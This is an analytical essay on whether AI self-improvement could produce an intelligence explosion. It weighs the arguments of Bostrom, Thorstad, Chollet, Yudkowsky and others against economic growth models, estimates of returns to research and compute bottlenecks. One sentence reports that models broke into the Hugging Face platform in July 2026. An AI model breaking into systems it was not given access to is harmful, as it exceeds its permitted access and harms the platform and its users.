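Bostrom offers several reasons to think that recalcitrance, the effort each further improvement takes, would be low. Engineers could quickly simplify the first emulation of a human brain, train a system on much more knowledge, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad thinks these are plausible ways to improve AI, but sees no reason to think that the improvements would be large enough, or last long enough, to produce superintelligence. He remarks that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped only to a limited extent. The comparison is a little unfair, because no single person has read the whole library.

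Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight could be enough, or that AI might suddenly improve once it relied mainly on general reasoning. Thorstad objects that Bostrom offers no evidence for either suggestion and so is only repeating the hope that an explosion is possible.

Bostrom's main evidence is Moore's law. He supposes that systems have doubled in capacity every eighteen months while people put in roughly constant effort. If so, each unit of improvement must have become easier as the systems improved. Once AI supplies the effort, and that effort grows with its intelligence, capacity grows hyperbolically.

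Thorstad denies both that the effort was constant and that intelligence doubled along with chip capacity. The research needed for each doubling of capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He infers that recalcitrance has been rising.

But this depends on what counts as a unit of improvement. If transistor counts doubled every two years over that period, they rose about three millionfold, and so did the number added each year. Effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort for each *extra transistor* fell by a factor of more than 100,000, while the effort for each *doubling* rose. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, growth would still be faster than exponential after correcting Bostrom's mistake about effort. If intelligence goes up by one step with each doubling, then recalcitrance has risen eighteenfold and Bostrom's conclusion fails.

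Thorstad's reply to Bostrom therefore relies heavily on his claim that intelligence lags behind hardware. I think that claim is more plausible than the alternative, but the dispute is about which scale to use, and the economic data alone can't settle that.

### Is there a single scale to climb?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject Altman's claim that the singularity has begun in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue it makes no sense to ask whether AI will "surpass" human intelligence, because there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI will beat nearly everyone at drafting a contract but is very bad at some things any child can do.

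*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* develops a more careful version of this view. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that no one can reduce this ability to a single number without making arbitrary choices. AI can be superhuman in one field and worse than people in another. Even within one field, it can combine brilliant insights with mistakes few people would make.

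This makes phrases such as "a thousand times more intelligent" very doubtful. A system might achieve a thousand times as many correct answers, a thousand times the speed or a thousand times the income without achieving the other two. Since the strong hypothesis is usually about orders of magnitude, its advocates need to say what quantity they mean.

Thorstad has the same problem, however. His claim that intelligence has grown only linearly, and more slowly than computing power, requires a scale for intelligence, so he can't also say that intelligence is unmeasurable. He avoids the contradiction by granting that the concept of general intelligence makes sense. He mentions one possible measure, which the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019: how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows.

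Chalmers can answer the objection that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale with the version of his argument that needs only G, an ability to produce systems with more of the same ability. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people and octopuses. We may not be able to rank them on one scale, but only people have nuclear weapons. He doesn't insist on calling this an intelligence gap ("then call it what you like").

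Chalmers's answer seems right to me, and it keeps the argument coherent. But research ability may itself be a bundle of skills, and advocates still have to find a bundle that improves together. A system might write excellent code but often fail to notice that an experiment has gone wrong. If each generation gets better at writing code but not at noticing failed experiments, the loop could stall.

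The weak hypothesis does not require a scale of intelligence. Safety testers could have trouble if AI systems suddenly got much better at hacking or biology, even if nobody could say how intelligent the systems were overall.

Riemer and Peter's second argument is that today's models can't improve themselves. A model's internal settings don't change while people use it. The models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 learned nothing from doing so. Making a model smarter takes another training run, with specialist chips and data that people have selected.

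Riemer and Peter are right about how these models work, but self-improvement doesn't require a model to change itself while it runs. In Good's original argument, a machine designs a different, better machine. Ord likewise counts as self-improvement both a system that modifies its own files and one that builds an entirely new system, whether people do most of the work or none of it. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that models already generate training data and write code that improves the software around them, but add that people start each of these processes. That is a good reason to doubt that AI improves itself without human help in 2026, but not to conclude that it never could.

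### Can a mind improve itself alone?

Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, objected to the idea of a mind that improves by working on itself. In his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which Yudkowsky's reply quotes at length, Chollet argues that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argues that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence, and that a clever person born ten thousand years ago would have had no books and a language of fewer than 5,000 words.

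If this is right, improving the brain alone is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else. Chollet also points out that people with very high IQs don't take over the world or solve problems in proportion to their intelligence. He thinks that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI over a long time, but that no individual could, and that a superhuman AI couldn't build something better than itself either. According to Mind Matters (2018), he predicts that intelligence will keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but at a linear pace.

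Yudkowsky objects to Chollet's move from "some experience is necessary" to "so much experience is necessary that progress will be slow", not to the idea that a mind needs an environment. An AI might need three days to learn to control an octopus's body, and Chollet's argument doesn't show that it would need thirty years. AlphaGo Zero surpassed what people had learned about Go over many generations in three days.

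Yudkowsky's best question is why Chollet's argument doesn't also apply to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on bodies and environments too, and even the cleverest can't build a rocket, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human could reach the Moon. We can learn little about how much minds could differ by comparing people, because all human brains are similar in size and design.

The Go example is weaker than Yudkowsky suggests. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself without leaving the computer. Finding out whether a new AI system is better at medicine or scientific research eventually requires testing it in the world. Yudkowsky allows for some of this. He imagines that progress might go fifty times faster if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only today's computers for their experiments. That number is a guess,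 but a fiftyfold speed-up would be more than enough for the weak hypothesis.

They also disagree about what history shows. Chollet thinks that science has progressed linearly, even though better science produces better tools for doing science. For example, he thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it did between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracies, an explanation that would need its own evidence. He cites world GDP against Chollet's more general claim that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress. This is a good counterexample, but exponential growth in GDP doesn't show that anything faster is likely.

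Other critics emphasise that human intelligence is social. The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* calls such comparisons a category error, because human intelligence comes from cooperation and shared meaning. This view doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. According to the blog post *The Intelligence Explosion*, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Science* that the usual picture of one godlike machine is wrong, and that people may already be living through the next explosion.

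Chollet's objection is strongest against the scenario of a lone machine that races ahead of everyone else. It is much weaker if companies give thousands of AI systems computers, libraries, experiments and human colleagues, because those systems would already have much of the environment and culture that he says intelligence needs.

### Are a thousand copies worth a thousand researchers?

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's mathematical answer to Thorstad doesn't depend on how intelligent each AI system becomes. In their model, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers of the same intelligence, which increases the amount of research.

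This avoids the problem that performance lags behind computing power, because it relies on having more systems rather than better ones. Ord notes that such models describe an explosion of labour or efficiency, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He sees them as roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

In the comments on a draft of the paper, one reader argued that an extra copy of an AI isn't worth as much as an extra human researcher. According to the reader, doubling a chatbot's thinking time doesn't make its answers twice as good, and five copies of ChatGPT won't produce research ideas five times as good. New human researchers bring their own training and background, whereas every copy of an AI has the same ones.

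Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different tasks at the same time, rather than all answering the same question. He asked readers to imagine Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company, and a machine that can duplicate her. The company could make a thousand Avas or hire a thousand more engineers. The Avas would start out identical, but people can retrain and come up with new ideas. The engineers would come from a limited pool of talent, so on average each new group would be worse than the last. He admitted that the equality between copies and researchers isn't true by definition, but was confident that it was approximately right.

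The reader accepted that a few Avas would add up almost perfectly, but thought a company made up entirely of Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with her blind spots built into everything it did. Science often advances through collaboration and fierce disagreement. The reader also suspected that Kirk-Giannini was imagining AI as a little person inside the computer.

Each of them seems right about part of the work. Copies of Ava could easily divide up the work of testing a thousand small changes to a training method, and her blind spots would matter little there. But the copies might all make the same mistake when deciding which line of research to abandon. A company could give them different training or instructions, but whether they would then really disagree is an empirical question.

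Human researchers don't combine their abilities perfectly either. Yudkowsky mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He attributes their failure to combine their abilities well to the slowness of human speech. Copies of an AI could exchange information much faster, but they would still share blind spots.

The mathematics in Ord's paper shows how much depends on this. A number called λ (lambda) measures how well researchers add up when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times as much. Another number, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed supply of chips, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to

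efficiency^(1 + λ − β)

Growth is faster than exponential, and reaches infinity in the model, only if the exponent is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β. If β is 0.7, for illustration, and copies add up perfectly (λ = 1), the exponent is 1.3 and there is an explosion. If λ is instead 0.5, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Two people who agree about how hard ideas are to find could therefore still disagree about whether there will be an explosion, because they disagree about how well copies add up.

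Unlike most of the other objections, this one also affects the weak hypothesis, since a burst of progress would probably depend on running many automated researchers at once. But a company could make up for some of the duplication by running more of them. If ideas were no harder to find than before, making research ten times faster would take ten times as many researchers with a λ of 1, a hundred times as many with a λ of 0.5, and ten thousand times as many with a λ of 0.25.

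## Do diminishing returns stop self-improvement?

Research has diminishing returns when each further improvement takes more effort than the one before. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the rate of improvement in various fields with the amount of research that went into them. If a field needs twice as many researchers to keep improving at its old rate, each researcher has become half as productive.

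Computer chips are the most famous case. Thorstad found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so the productivity of chip research halved about once a decade.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues looked at total factor productivity, which is how much output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that it grew by an average of 1.41% a year in the United States from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Over that period, productivity grew by a factor of about 2.5 and research effort by a factor of nearly 30.

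The effort figure is rough. Bloom and colleagues divided spending on intellectual property by researchers' wages, which they approximated with the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Graduates in 1949 were very different from graduates in 2014. But the measure would have to overstate the growth of research effort more than tenfold to close the gap.

These figures look bad for an intelligence explosion, but chips and the whole economy turn out to be very different once we count doublings. Transistor numbers doubled about every two years, or 21 times in all, while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of transistors. In the whole economy, research effort doubled almost five times and productivity only 1.3 times, which is 0.27 doublings of productivity for each doubling of effort. (Bloom and colleagues' own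 method gives about 0.32.)

This ratio is the return to research. It matters for AI because more efficient software can supply more researchers, as in Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model. Progress then speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the return is 2, doubling the research effort makes the software four times as efficient, which gives the company four times as many researchers. If the return is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, which doesn't supply enough researchers to double the effort again.

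Progress in chips didn't become explosive despite a return of about 5, because people did the research and more transistors didn't produce more researchers. But the history of chips shows that ideas can get much harder to find even in a field whose return is well above 1.

### The growth model

Charles Jones had already built a model of research with diminishing returns in 1995. It can be written as

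new improvements = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. λ and β have the same meanings as in Ord's formula: how well researchers add up, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same. When technology doubles, the researchers produce 1.4 times as many improvements as before. To keep the same percentage growth they would need to produce twice as many, so growth slows by about 30%. According to Jones, growth in the real economy hasn't faded away because the number of researchers keeps rising.

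Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this model to AI. Their A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a system of a given ability needs less computing power to train. For example, they estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They add a second quantity, C, for the capabilities of AI systems, which depend on algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used in training.

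Efficiency now affects future improvements in two ways. As in Jones's model, past progress directly makes the next improvement easier or harder to find. More efficient algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

They measure both effects as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The total elasticity, E, is

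E = (effect of A on new improvements) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on new improvements)

Suppose that raising A by 1% directly raises the number of new improvements by 0.4% and also raises capabilities by 0.5%, and that each 1% rise in capabilities adds 1.4% to new improvements. Then E is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4, or 1.1. Ideas are still getting harder to find, since 0.4 is well below 1, but the help from AI adds 0.7, which more than makes up for it.

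If E is above 1, progress speeds up even with no growth in human labour or computing power from outside. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. Like some other economists, they reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity. E can be above 1 while people still do part of the research, and it can be below 1 even when AI does all of it. Good overlooks this second possibility when he says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

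### What happens on either side of the threshold

When A doubles, new improvements arrive 2^E times as fast, but the next doubling needs twice as many, so it takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the last. The table is based on a first doubling of 12 months and a constant E.

| E | First four doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
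| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years | No limit |
| 0.9 | 12, 12.9, 13.8, 14.8 | 14 years | No limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | No limit |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years | 41 months |

At the threshold, the answer in the last column changes from never to a date. The column before shows a much smaller difference, with the time to a thousandfold gain differing by only about six years between an E of 0.9 and an E of 1.1. Someone watching the first few doublings might not be able to tell the two apart.

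The infinity at 41 months comes from applying the equation long after it stops describing anything real. With an E of 1.5, the 21st doubling takes less than nine hours and the 41st takes 30 seconds. Nobody can design, train and test a new AI system in 30 seconds, and by then the software would have to be about a trillion times as efficient as at the start. Physicists often treat an infinity in a model as a sign that some process the model leaves out must take over first, and Ord suggests reading these models the same way.

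### How large are the returns in software?

Nobody can yet measure the return to automated AI research, so economists estimate it from the work of human programmers. The simplest method is to divide the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort.

The main software example in Erdil and colleagues' survey is Stockfish, a chess program, for which they estimate a return of about 0.83. They had much less data on other kinds of software, and their 90% intervals are very wide:

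- Computer vision: 0.82 to 2.42
- Reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error: 0.46 to 3.67
- Solving logical formulas: 1.28 to 6.90
- Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints: 0.25 to 3.10

Only the interval for logical formulas lies entirely above 1, and none of the four lies entirely below it.

Estimating λ and β separately is difficult partly because research effort and technology tend to rise together. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, they track each other so closely that 67 years of figures are only about as useful for this purpose as three. The return is easier to estimate because it depends only on the ratio λ/β. But how quickly growth accelerates above the threshold depends on λ and β individually, so the data are better evidence of which side of the threshold a field is on than of what would happen next.

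Kirk-Giannini and Davidson used these estimates to defend the singularity hypothesis, and a reader of their draft questioned two of the numbers. The draft gave the lower end of the interval for computer vision as 0.082 instead of 0.82, which made it look possible that vision research had almost no return. Kirk-Giannini corrected this. The reader also pointed out that the draft gave linear programming a return of 1.51, while the median in the survey is 1.077. Kirk-Giannini explained that he had meant to use the simple estimates, which he thinks depend less on modelling choices, but had taken one figure from the wrong column, so that a 1.58 should have been 1.66. The gap between 1.51 and 1.077 therefore seems to come from the two methods, not from a mistake. Both figures are above 1, but 1.077 is only slightly above it.

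Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives most weight to language models because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months, but some of that decline came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a halving time of six months for both.

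The number of people at leading AI companies has recently grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, software that doubles in efficiency every six months has a return of about 1.6. If the doubling takes eight months, the return is 1.2, and if it takes 14 months, the return is 0.7. The uncertainty in the doubling time is therefore enough to move the return across the threshold of 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects the published estimates, including two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds a new one:

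| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None | 1–4 |

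Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But the estimates are less independent than they look in the table, because Davidson and Ho each co-wrote two of the five sources, and the sources often use the same data.

They also share some likely errors, which bias the estimated return in different directions. Efficiency figures leave out most of AI systems' new abilities, so they probably understate progress and therefore the return. Many effort figures count only people, although AI companies also use rapidly growing amounts of computing power for experiments. Counting this computing power as research effort would lower the estimated return.

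A more serious problem is that software may have improved partly because computers got bigger. Tadepalli cites Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale were responsible for a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for everything else. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff, that 2.6-fold gain implies a return of about 0.1. Tadepalli relies most on an estimate of about 1.4, which comes from the falling price of running openly available models.

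### What a return of 1.2 would mean

If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency and the return is 1.2, E can't be above about 1.17, because λ can't be above 1 in Jones's model. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold gain then takes at least six years, compared with ten at a steady pace, which is a fairly gentle acceleration. An E of 1.5 requires a return of at least 2.

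Progress could still be very fast if automation sped up research at the start. Suppose that replacing human researchers with many more AI ones cuts the first doubling from 12 months to two. With an E of 1.17, the thousandfold gain takes about a year. Even with an E of 0.5, the first three doublings take 2, 2.8 and 4 months, so the company gets three years' worth of software progress in less than nine months. Progress then slows, and the tenth doubling takes almost four years.

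So if returns are below 1, the strong singularity hypothesis would be false, but the weak one could still be true. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore model the size of an explosion as depending on the initial speed-up and the distance to fundamental limits as well as on the return. They estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year.

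A return above 1 isn't quite enough for self-sustaining acceleration either. It would be enough if doubling software efficiency doubled the amount of useful research, as it would if every extra copy of the AI did as much as a full researcher. If doubling efficiency adds only 0.7 of a doubling to research effort, a return of 1.2 shrinks to 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84, which is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues include this conversion in their condition for acceleration, and their rough calibration puts AI below the threshold for now.

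### Cheaper AI and smarter AI

Jones's model adds all researchers together, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Models that count copies of an AI system have the same flaw.

Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Tadepalli treats cost and quality within a task as interchangeable, so a system that writes better code for the same money counts as more efficient.

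If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks AI can't do, and those tasks limit overall progress. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another, AI that can do half the tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, however efficient it becomes. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the company's chips supply the same amount of AI labour for more tasks, so each task gets less. A self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns on efficiency and capability to each exceed 1.

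Tadepalli's main estimates of the return are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). In a simulation that drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect only what has been published so far.

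The simulation is more useful for showing which uncertainty matters most. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run would therefore do more to settle the question than better data on any other input.

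The capability estimate is high, but there is reason to doubt it. It depends on the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli combines the growth of this horizon with the spread of lengths among 96 METR tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still required people. But METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, and nobody knows how closely they match AI researchers' daily work. For example, an experienced researcher may take only a few minutes to decide which project to abandon, yet that decision may be very hard to automate.

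The model also doesn't cover AI research that needs no people, since it assumes that some tasks always require humans. It would treat an AI system with better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient system. Advocates who expect such judgement to drive the explosion could accept all of Tadepalli's figures and still think they leave out the most important part.

### Ceilings and damping

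In Jones's model, diminishing returns slow progress but never stop it, because the equation contains no ceiling. With an E of 0.5, efficiency grows forever, roughly with the square of time.

Ord lists several possible limits on self-improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict some chaotic systems. Well below that level, the best possible neural network may get much less out of a chip than some other design would, and the data available for training may not contain what a system needs to learn certain skills. The AI that starts the process may also have weaknesses that make it stall early. An intelligence explosion could therefore end before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself.

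A ceiling can have almost no effect until a system gets close to it. In one of Ord's examples, growth starts out exponential and a damping term gradually takes over:

new improvements = kA − kA²/K

Here k sets the speed and K is the ceiling. The damping term removes a share A/K of the improvements. If the ceiling is 1,000, the term removes 1% of improvements when A is 10, half when A is 500, and all when A is 1,000. A company that measured its progress when A was 10 could easily miss the 1%, and could not tell whether the ceiling was 1,000 or a million.

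Some parts of AI development have more obvious limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use 50% of what the chip can do, further improvements can at most double their performance. AI that is very good at this work might cause a growth spurt, with E above 1 for a while, and then run out of improvements to make. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will probably help most where results are easy to check.

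The history of algorithms partly supports both sides. Forethought cites a study of how well many types of algorithm handled very large problems over several decades. Close to half of the types hardly improved, while around a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average. Some software evidently reaches its limit early, but a lot of it can keep improving for a long time.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models how an approaching limit would end an intelligence explosion. He divides the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. The ratio can start above 1 and fall below it as the limit approaches, much as a disease's reproduction number falls when people become immune.

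In Burtsev's example, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI. The difficulty is 2/(1 − capability), so it rises from 2 at the start to 4 at the halfway point and 10 at 0.8. If the strength of the feedback stays at 5, the ratio of feedback to difficulty falls from 2.5 at the start to 1 at a capability of 0.6, and gains fade after that. Purely for illustration, Burtsev places human-level AI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. With those values, AI would pass the human level while its progress was still self-reinforcing, but would have to cover much of the distance to superintelligence without that reinforcement. A new approach to AI could move the limit and start the process again.

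More money and computing power speed up progress in Burtsev's basic model without changing this ratio, so the speed of progress alone doesn't prove whether AI is improving itself in a runaway way. The time it takes to build each successor also limits how fast the feedback can work. If the ratio is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the feedback can double an initial gain at most about every ten months, however many researchers the company has.

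Ord thinks such delays could give an explosion several phases. Growth would first speed up as AI took over research and shortened each cycle. Once the cycles could get no shorter, growth would settle into a steady exponential, much faster than today's, and then level off as the systems approached a ceiling. The steady exponential phase could still transform the world, even though E would be above 1 only in the first phase.

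This makes current measurements harder to interpret, because they cover only a short stretch of the curve. An E above 1 this year is evidence for an explosion and an E below 1 is evidence against one, but returns could collapse after two more doublings, or rise as AI takes over more of the work. Critics who rely on diminishing returns therefore need to show that these are strong enough to keep E below 1 now and in the future, while advocates need to show that E will stay above 1 for many doublings. The answer depends on how strong diminishing returns are, not just on whether they exist, and estimates of E so far fall on both sides of 1.

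## Could a bottleneck stop it even if returns are good?

A return to research above 1 leads to an explosion only if a company can turn more AI researchers into more research. If the researchers are all waiting for the same chips, doubling their number may add very little. A bottleneck is an input that can't grow with the others and so limits the whole process, and AI research may have several.

### The arithmetic of a slow step

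Suppose a research project takes 100 days. AI makes 90 days' worth of the work ten times faster and does nothing for the other 10. The project now takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so no AI could make it more than ten times faster without also speeding up the remaining work. Thorstad, who credits the argument to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, concludes that self-improvement will slow down unless engineers overcome every major bottleneck.

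The slow work also takes up a larger share of the time as everything else speeds up. Its share rises from 10% to 53% (10 days out of 19), which gives the company a strong reason to speed it up too. Halving it to 5 days would raise the limit on the overall speedup from ten times to twenty.

This arithmetic assumes that doing more of the fast work can't make up for a shortage of the slow work. Economists call two inputs complements if each is of little use without the other, like buses and drivers, and substitutes if more of one can largely replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power and a company responds by using 2% more computing power per worker, σ is 2. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

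A standard formula shows how much depends on σ. Suppose the amount of computing power is fixed and has a weight of 10%, while labour has a weight of 90%. If L is the amount of labour compared with the start, research output is

(0.1 + 0.9 × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

| σ | Research output with ten times the labour | Research output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
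| 0.5 | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 7.4 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 | 7.9 times (a limiting case) | No limit |
| 2.6 | 8.8 times | No limit |

The row for 0.5 corresponds to the slow-step arithmetic. There is a limit only if σ is below 1, and even then it can be so high that it hardly matters. Critics who show only that labour and computing power are complements therefore haven't shown that a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion.

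### Where AI research could get stuck

Experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas, is the most obvious possible bottleneck, because new training methods eventually have to be tested. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Automated researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

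Companies can buy more chips, choose their experiments more carefully or test ideas on small models first. Tadepalli's simulation leaves out this bottleneck and covers only whether AI can replace human mental work.

Training compute could also run short. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in training efficiency came from changes that help more at larger scale. If that continues, a company with a fixed supply of chips could automate all its research and still find few improvements that work at the scale its chips allow. It would then need more chips, or a way to find ideas that also work in smaller models.

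Data may matter as much as algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues quote, argues that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Better filtering of the text that models learn from seems to be a one-time gain, since a company can remove the same bad text only once. But companies can keep producing exercises for later stages of training, and AI could help design them. Others think most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case data won't be a bottleneck.

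Human judgement could also be in short supply. In a guest post on Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. At that rate, a model would complete a project of twenty such tasks about 5% of the time, if its success on each task were independent of the others. The real odds could be better, because models can catch some of their own mistakes, or worse, because many research tasks take far longer than 15 minutes.

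A human bottleneck can be eased without removing people entirely. Burtsev's model of self-improvement includes the share of AI's potential contribution that survives testing and reaches the next system. This share can be high even if people check everything, as long as they check it efficiently. Removing everyone from the laboratory could still leave it low if most of the AI's results turned out to be wrong.

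Finally, a long training run takes time no matter how clever the researchers are. In Burtsev's model, if the ratio of feedback to difficulty is 1.5, shortening the development cycle from six months to one would cut the shortest time in which an initial gain could double from about ten months to less than two. Companies could shorten the cycle by training smaller models or by using more chips for each run, but using more chips for one run leaves fewer for everything else.

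### Can more researchers make up for scarce compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's DeepMind and China's DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is the same as in Ord's formula. The gains from adding researchers must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas (λ greater than β). If σ is below 1, adding researchers eventually stops helping, so an explosion requires percentage improvements to get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

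Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 from the companies' spending decisions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and labor are substitutes.

But AI models also got much bigger, so testing an idea on something close to the largest model took more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which counts how many large experiments a company can run instead of how much computing power it has. The cost of a large experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers adds nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't help either, because they increase the effective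 computing power for experiments and for final training runs equally.

The two versions give opposite answers for the same companies in the same years. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version. But if that version were right, accounting for the growth of training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet the estimate changed enormously.

The data behind both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially doubtful because,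 as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, they in effect assume that the number of large experiments never changed.

They also report several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. In one, a different way of calculating the price of computing power lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which technically makes labour and computing power complements. The practical difference is small, because with the weights in the table above, a σ of 0.89 would still let unlimited labour increase research output by a factor of more than 100 million.

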